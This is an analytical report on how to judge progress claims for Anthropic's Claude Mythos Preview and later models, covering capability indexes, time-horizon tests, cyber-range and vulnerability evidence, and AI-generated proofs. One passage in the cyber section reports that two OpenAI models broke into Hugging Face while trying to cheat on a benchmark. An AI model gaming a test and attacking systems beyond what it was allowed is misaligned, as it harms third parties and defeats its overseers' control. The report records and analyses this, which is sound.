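A five-month lead gives a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and about 2.1 if it is Opus 4.5, 4.4 months earlier. The same model can therefore support a claim that progress doubled in speed or that it more than tripled, depending on the breakpoint, so the lead in months is a steadier measure than the ratio.

Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and by repeating the calculation for past releases with only the data available at the time. To get error bars, it also recalculated the scores 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars were large for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, which random selection can't remove because every selection comes from the tests the company already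 chose to track.

### Anthropic's explanation of the gain

A faster pace would matter most if AI had caused it, because each model could then speed up work on the next. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused it, or at least had not doubled the pace, and gave four reasons.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews in which the staff responsible for the advances said they had no significant help from AI. The company admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the research was confidential, although it gave external reviewers more detail. Anthropic had a stake in the answer, because an AI-driven doubling would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

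The second reason is that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came mostly from earlier, weaker models, so the slope leading up to it does not measure what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

Third, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought even the fourfold estimate was too high and preferred 1.6, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast.

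Anthropic also followed up early reports from staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Anthropic's account omits one likely cause, the model's size. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and suggested that it was about five times larger. A jump in size makes gains arrive sooner, but a company can't repeat it every two months. The smaller Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched nine days later, fits this explanation. In its system card, Anthropic put it 1.0 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

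### Eight months of progress in two

Some outside readers accepted the steepest slope as accurate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after releasing Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Multiplying those two months by the ratio of 4.28 gives about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate.

The chart shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. At 15.7 points a year, that 8-point gain gives a smaller estimate of six months of progress. Anthropic's later figure of 5.8 points above trend implies a lead of about five months, or seven months of progress in two months. All these estimates indicate a real jump on Anthropic's scale, but the eight-month estimate uses the most favourable breakpoint.

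The slope after Opus 4.6 depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, so an ordinary error in that one score would change the result a great deal. Someone reading the chart in April could not tell whether progress had sped up or Mythos Preview was a one-time jump.

The AECI trend also contains only Anthropic's models, so a company that had fallen behind its rivals could show a sudden jump by catching up. *How good is Mythos?* checked for this by estimating where Mythos Preview would fall on Epoch's public index, which covers all developers. Epoch had tested the model before its release but published no score. Using Epoch's benchmarks, the paper estimated a score of 160.4, which is about one month ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the estimate to 161.5, or about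 two months ahead. Both estimates use scores that Anthropic reported, so they check its choice of index but not its measurements.

The two indexes also seem to weight skills differently. Todd guessed that Anthropic's contains more programming and long tasks, while Epoch's responds more to advanced mathematics. If so, Mythos Preview could have been well ahead of trend in software and close to it elsewhere. The individual scores roughly fit that pattern. On cybersecurity tests alone, Epoch AI later put the model about seven months ahead.

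Todd also repeated a claim that Anthropic had set the scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that this had inflated its higher numbers. Such an error would make conversions to Epoch's scale inaccurate, but it would multiply both slopes by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

The last problem is which date to plot. Most points on a trend line are public releases, but Mythos Preview was never released to the public. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February, and most models probably have a similar period of internal use before release. A model plotted at its announcement therefore looks ahead of models plotted when customers got them. The public got its first model of this class on 9 June, two months after the April announcement. By the formula above, if a model has a five-month lead when plotted two months after the breakpoint, plotting it two months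 later cuts the lead to three months and the ratio from 3.5 to 1.75.

### METR's March test

METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The news site Tokenfeed pointed out that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were long enough to measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a model's horizon precisely. If each task takes a person 24 hours and the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is the horizon and t is the task's length, a model with an 8.5-hour horizon should succeed on 26% of them, or 1.3 of the five. A model with a 16-hour horizon should succeed on two, and one with a 55-hour horizon on 3.5. The two ends of the published interval therefore differ by only about two successful tasks, so a broken task or a lucky run could move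 the estimate by many hours.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the fit on random resamples of the tasks. Some resamples contain very few of the long tasks, so almost no data constrain the upper end of the fitted curve. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stressed that readers should take these error bars seriously.

The lower end is firmer because the suite has about 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours. We can reasonably conclude that the model's horizon was above 8.5 hours and probably 16 hours or more. The 55-hour figure is not an upper bound on the horizon, because METR had too few tasks that could have shown such a limit.

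The 16-hour floor does not settle whether Mythos Preview was a jump. METR's interval for the model overlaps almost completely with its interval for Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lower limit rose, which is some evidence of improvement. Todd had predicted a horizon of around 40 hours from Anthropic's index, and an extrapolation from the eight-month reading gave 87 hours. METR's test could not distinguish either figure from 16 hours.

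Another outside test also gave only a lower bound on the model's ability. Testers gave an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. They estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Anthropic said that a lack of time limited how many experiments the model could run. It also said that the problem was unusually easy to check, so the result may not carry over to most research.

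### Fable 5 as a later check

The first public evidence came with Claude Fable 5, the safeguarded version of the successor model Mythos 5. After its release in June, Epoch AI gave it an ECI of 161 (interval 156 to 169). ProPakistani, a news site, reported that this put it first among 198 models, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and that Anthropic had not led the index since 2024. Epoch AI later revised the scores to 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two models are effectively tied, because the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

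Anthropic had been behind for a long time, which supports the view that it was catching up. Its best score on Epoch's scale rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June. The industry trend is 14 points a year, so Anthropic made more than six months of progress in four months. The highest score from any company rose at a rate closer to the trend, just under 15 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5.

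Mythos Preview was probably no stronger overall than its successor, Fable 5, which suggests an ECI of about 162 or less. That is in line with the outside estimates of 160 to 161.5 and makes very high estimates unlikely. Fable 5 is a later model with different training, so its results can't establish what Mythos Preview scored in April. If the outside estimates are right, the public could buy a model of about the same general ability when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Both indexes are uncertain by several points, so a lead of a few months is still possible.

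A near-tie on a general index also doesn't rule out a large lead in particular skills. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Fable 5 solved 88% of FrontierMath's hardest tier in Epoch's own tests, while GPT-5.5 solved about 75%. Anthropic's strongest claims in April were about software, so testing the original snapshot on private programming tasks would check them more directly than these mathematics results do.

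In tests before the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic had reported 56.8% without tools for Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5's safeguards passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 got all of those wrong, Fable 5 scored 58% on the questions it answered itself, which is the highest rate consistent with the overall result. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview is below that maximum, although the two testers' set-ups may differ.

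### Refusals and the loss of access

The safeguards caused more trouble on other benchmarks, and testers had to decide how to score the blocked questions. They could count refusals as failures, score only the questions that Fable 5 answered, or let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked ones, which measures the product a customer gets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reported that in tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with Opus 4.8's help and 55.6% with refusals counted as failures. The same choice changed its overall score on Vals AI's index by only 0.2 points, because most of that index covers fields that the safeguards don't block.

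The share of refusals was larger, about 35%, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to a weaker model. Anthropic's own coding tool showed the switch only in a separate log, so a tester who looked only at the answers could have credited Fable 5 with the weaker model's work.

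ARC Prize would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. That would have put the foundation's private questions on Anthropic's servers, and once a developer has stored questions, testers can no longer be certain that they will be new to its next model.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by Willison (2026), the order cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order.

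Three days is too short for a careful evaluation. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon test. Testers with early access, such as Artificial Analysis, had finished their main tests, but others could no longer start. No outside tester could repeat a surprising result. Neither the restricted model nor its public counterpart was available for comparison during those weeks.

The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*). Testers who repeated a June test in July could therefore get a different score on security tasks even if the underlying model had not changed.

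## Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities: outside tests and public counts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that AI models had learned over the past year to find vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, and that the new model was "a leap in these cyber skills". A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone make the software do things its owner doesn't permit, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw. An attacker needs both, but a model that is good at finding flaws may be poor at exploiting them.

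Outsiders could check parts of this claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Microsoft and a few others had access to the model and ran their own tests on it. Software companies also publish the flaws they fix, so anyone can count those. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to selected organisations, has found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, but this figure is harder to check because many of them are still secret.

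### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of its ECI method. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Epoch called this unambiguous evidence of a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The size of the jump is much less certain, since the two intervals overlap.

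Much of the gain came from a few tests. ExploitBench gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine and awards partial credit for each step towards full control of the program. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws in several kinds of software. Its makers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow full control, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score, and got similar results with any ceiling of 50% or more.

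Other scores in the index are weaker evidence. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the jump is a set of flawed cryptocurrency programs. Anthropic built this benchmark and reported its own model's perfect score on it. The security company XBOW supplied results from a private benchmark, and Epoch could not confirm further details about it. Some benchmarks also count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has an 83% chance of solving a task within eight attempts, so these tests saturate early.

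### Why CyberGym gave a different answer

*How good is Mythos?* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May. Its strongest evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in which a model reads a description of a flaw and has to exploit the flaw to crash the program. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The gap of about 20 tasks is small enough to be chance. When the analysis pooled CyberGym with tests by AISI and Microsoft, Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead.

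The disagreement arose partly because testers used two snapshots of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the one Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Microsoft's published score came from the early snapshot. The May analysis also appeared before AISI reported its tests of the stronger snapshot. It therefore partly compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were using.

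The two analyses also disagree about whether CyberGym is saturated. *How good is Mythos?* treated it as a good test on which models could still score much higher. Epoch suspects that scores are already close to the highest achievable, because the instructions don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described. Anthropic reported that frontier models cause a crash in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts, so many recorded failures may be successful crashes through the wrong flaw. Epoch also judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the intended flaw.

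The significance of a small lead depends heavily on the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a model could attain. On the scale that the ECI uses, ln(s/(1 − s)), the step from 81.8% to 83.1% is a gain of 0.09 if a perfect model would score 100%. If the ceiling is actually 84% and s is the share of the attainable score, the same step is a gain of 0.91, about ten times as much. Nobody has established the true ceiling, so the CyberGym result is compatible with a large lead but is not evidence for one.

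How the tests are combined also matters. *How good is Mythos?* took the median across benchmarks, which hardly changes when a model makes a very large gain on a minority of them. Its sample included Microsoft's test, which measures the defensive skill of writing rules to detect attacks, but not ExploitBench or ExploitGym, where Epoch found some of the largest gains.

Epoch's conclusion about exploiting flaws is better supported, because Epoch used the snapshot that partners had and tests that left more room for higher scores. But *How good is Mythos?* rightly points out that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token, so a user with a fixed budget could run it for much longer.

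Epoch's later figures also make the restricted model's lead look modest. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Mythos Preview scored 165 on the cyber index, GPT-5.5 scored 162 and GPT-5.4 scored 157. Mythos Preview's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller than the five points OpenAI's public models had gained between March and April. Mantell and Stewart warned that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

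### AISI's tests in April and May

AISI wrote and ran its own tasks, so its results depend less on Anthropic than most of the other evidence. It began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

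AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But *How good is Mythos?* pointed out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. The first full completion therefore made the advance look more sudden than it was.

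AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens while the model was still making progress, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. However, the network had no defenders and the test did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm, which made the attack easier. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

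Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system. It got stuck in the office IT section, so the attempt showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

In May AISI tested a newer snapshot, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, so a model that finishes The Last Ones 45% of the time could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six in another. The Cooling Tower result is a clearer sign of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

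By then Anthropic no longer had the only model that could finish one of the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one model family.

AISI also tracks models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded the faster rate. It was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a one-time jump. Since models from two rival companies exceeded the trend within weeks of each other, an error in one model's score is unlikely to explain the results.

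### How soon other models passed it

AISI spent the following months building harder ranges. In December it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the network's design, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in.

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
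|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first test | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, first test | Cooling Tower | None |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer snapshot | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer snapshot | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
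| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 results because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

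A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, making the test easier than AISI had intended. Without a rerun, their success rate from the planned starting point is unknown. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures are some evidence that the error alone was not enough to make the range easy.

The network also had no security team watching it. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, and a real company might have noticed the intruder in that time and cut off its access. AISI had said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Success on those ranges would be much stronger evidence that the model could attack well-defended companies.

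AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't apply to the public versions. The December results suggest rapid progress since April, but they don't directly compare the Astra models with Mythos Preview, because AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on this range.

Mantell and Stewart listed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 171 on Epoch's cyber index in October, six points above Mythos Preview. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so a model on general sale overtook the restricted one in about five months. However, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards keep customers from using all of that ability. The security-testing company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing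 GPT-6 Astra*).

A security incident in July gave some evidence from outside a simulation. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model had together broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Epoch AI (2026), they combined at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that the pair could attack a real company, but not what either model could do alone. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed on Zero Energy, which is consistent with the internal model having contributed much of the attack, although the two targets were very different.

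### Counting disclosed vulnerabilities

Most of these tests measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that the best models had not saturated. In a private Anthropic test, a model searches code for a flaw and then tries to exploit it. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash on 76.7% of the tasks, and the public Opus 4.8 did so on 61.5%. However, the test combines finding and exploiting flaws, and outsiders can't rerun it.

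Epoch therefore turned to public records. A vulnerability that a company discloses usually gets an entry, with a severity rating, in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch counted high-severity and critical entries from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. In June it reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026).

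Epoch AI later raised the old monthly record from about 440 to about 490 and the June count to about 1,550, which reduced the ratio of June to the old record to a little over three. The July count was about 2,500, roughly five times the old record.

The timing of the rise suggests that Mythos Preview had a large effect, but organisations were also searching much harder. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. A company that spends ten times as much on searching and finds five times as many flaws has a higher count, but it finds half as many flaws per dollar. The startup AISLE claims that small, freely downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this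 is only partial evidence that older models could have produced the same rise.

The best way to separate ability from effort would be to give an older and a newer model the same code and the same budget, then compare the confirmed flaws. The nearest example is curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and reported four others that were false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. However, curl is an unusually hard case because people and other tools had already removed the easier flaws.

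Glasswing partners gave more favourable accounts. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Partners received free credits, so their accounts are not neutral. From all this, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was very capable at finding flaws but that earlier models had already been good at it. The clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Both save human work, so they could raise the number of published flaws even if Mythos Preview found few that earlier models would have missed.

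Batch disclosure could also make the rise look more sudden. Anthropic's partners were using the model before the April announcement, and companies often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, so several months of discoveries can appear at once. The count would normally fall after one large batch, but it was higher in July. Several batches in a row, however, would look like a steady increase. If companies published the date they found each flaw, researchers could plot discoveries instead of announcements.

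Those dates would also show how much of the rise was due to reporting delay. A vulnerability published in July may come from a search in April. Anthropic's undisclosed findings could keep the monthly count high for some time, even without further improvement in models. A slower rise in a single month would also be poor evidence that models had stopped improving.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the organisations among the 21 that had access to Mythos Preview with those that did not. A rise only among those with access would suggest that the model and its credits were responsible, while wider interest or other companies' models might have contributed if the others saw a similar rise. For now, the records strongly suggest that AI-assisted searching finds many real flaws, but they do not show how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them than earlier models.

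### Cyber incidents after Fable 5

If powerful public models made attacks much easier, the number of victims might also rise. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reported that the share who had experienced a cyber incident had not detectably increased since the launch of Fable 5.

This is weak evidence about Fable 5's ability. Its safeguards block many cyber requests, and it was unavailable for most of June. Criminals may also prefer to attack companies, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Fixes for newly found flaws could have prevented other attacks. The polls could also miss a small rise. If each had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June, a rise to 12.5% in September, an increase of a quarter, would still be within the usual margin of error for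 the difference between the two polls.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks in which the attackers used or probably used AI, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 in 2025. But growth did not clearly speed up after the spring. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 cases, which is 2.5 times the 2025 total, while the 2025 total was about three times that of 2024.

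Like the vulnerability counts, the database's totals depend on how hard people search and how long reports take to arrive. Security companies may now look harder for signs of AI, one investigation can reveal several attacks, and reports still to come will add to the 2026 total. Only 119 of the 289 entries since 2023 name the model, so most can't be linked to a particular release. Better evidence would come from a fixed group of companies that recorded when each break-in began and investigated every one the same way.

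Freely downloadable models may soon make it possible to test whether safeguards explain the flat poll, because users can remove the safeguards from these models. The best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cyber index in October, two points below GPT-5.5. If polls with larger samples still show no increase once such models are widely used, safeguards will be a less convincing explanation.

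## Mathematical proofs from unreleased models

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without using the model that wrote it, whereas they need access to a model to test how well it breaks into networks. Proofs are therefore some of the strongest public evidence about internal models. A correct proof shows that a model, with whatever help it had, solved one problem, but it is much weaker evidence of how many other problems the model could solve, or at what cost.

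### Two gold medals in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, pointed out. OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits, with no internet or other tools. Only 26 of the 630 contestants did better, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

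The olympiad's coordinators graded and certified the proofs from Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, using the same criteria as for students, IT-Online reported. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each of its model's proofs independently and then agree on a score, according to a statement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei that Willison quoted.

TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reported an objection from Thang Luong of Google DeepMind that OpenAI had not followed the official marking guidelines. Luong worked for a rival, but the marking mattered because losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver instead of gold. OpenAI posted the proofs online, so other mathematicians could mark them.

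Google's subscribers got what Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, called a "lightweight version" of Deep Think, not the medal-winning model. When Google released this faster version, it said the model had reached bronze level on the same olympiad in internal tests. As with o3, the announced model was stronger than the one customers could use. Both announcements still gave a fair idea of what public models would later be able to do. By the following spring, the public GPT-5.4 was getting nearly full marks on the US olympiad.

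### What a computer can check

Many AI-generated proofs now come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. People still have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explained. For example, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow requires any outside force on the fluid to be smooth. If someone left out that condition, a correct proof of an easier theorem could pass Lean's check.

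In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an internal model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof exists only as an enormous Lean file, which a computer can check. Once people have checked that the file states the hypothesis correctly, nobody needs to trust the company or even understand the proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expected that the proof would take some time to digest.

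A Lean proof guarantees that the answer is correct, but it doesn't establish how capable the model is. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) wrote out the usual claim about capability as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks with some success rate. A Lean proof specifies the task, but not the expense, the supervision, the success rate or the model snapshot that found the proof. Tao complained that most public evidence covers successes and not failures, and often omits the number of attempts, the human help and the computing power.

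### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Solving it requires proving any one of four statements. Two rule out a breakdown. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the other two, which say that a flow can break down when a smooth force acts on it.

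OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went. On 1 September, the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents (copies of a new internal model that could run code and message each other) to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems by showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, can break down without any outside force.

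OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

People assigned different statements to different groups, chose Navier–Stokes as the most promising problem, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. The successful group had this guidance. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related problems, says that OpenAI staff first told him they had given the model only the problem statement, then corrected this during the same call.

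The proof also came from more than one snapshot of the model, which OpenAI had been training only since 28 August. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version.

The cost is known only roughly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate of "millions of dollars". A customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, OpenAI told reporters, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

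OpenAI disclosed some of its unsuccessful attempts. The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The other 170 billion led to the Euler result, but OpenAI reported no solution to the other five open Millennium problems. It cut the work on those five short, so they are not clear failures. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof settled about two months later.

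### The dispute over the method

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster revealed that he and Alpöge had proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They had built on a method from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, that combines infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow into a single flow that breaks down. The combined force in their earlier results was not smooth, so those results did not meet the conditions of the Millennium problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge achieved a smooth force for the Euler equations on 15 August, with help from several companies' AI models.

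Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about this progress and adopted the same method. The use of a force made him suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and he said he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them. He added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

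OpenAI agrees that the rumour about the pair prompted its effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, called Buckmaster's allegations false and said the model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. According to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly.

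OpenAI changed its position on the training data within days. It first wrote that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that OpenAI then told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Those two months include the advance of 15 August, but the pair had been working for about a year, so this denial does not cover their earlier drafts.

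The agents could also have found the method without the drafts. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already presented their approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had told some groups to look for a breakdown under a force, since this is one of the official ways to solve the problem.

The dispute affects how much credit the model deserves for originality, but not whether it solved the problem. Even if the idea of using a smooth force came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, they did not have a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations in September, and OpenAI's system completed a proof that nobody else had. The originality of its Euler result is less in doubt, because that result involved no outside force and the pair's did. Tao reported that in November the pair, relying heavily on AI, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can also break down without a force.

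### HAWK and three other proofs

Companies disclosed different details about other results from 2026. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery by quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew their proposal the next day, which is convincing outside confirmation, although the result was an attack rather than a proof of a famous theorem. Because Anthropic named the model and gave the time and cost, this result is easier to compare with later work than most of the others.

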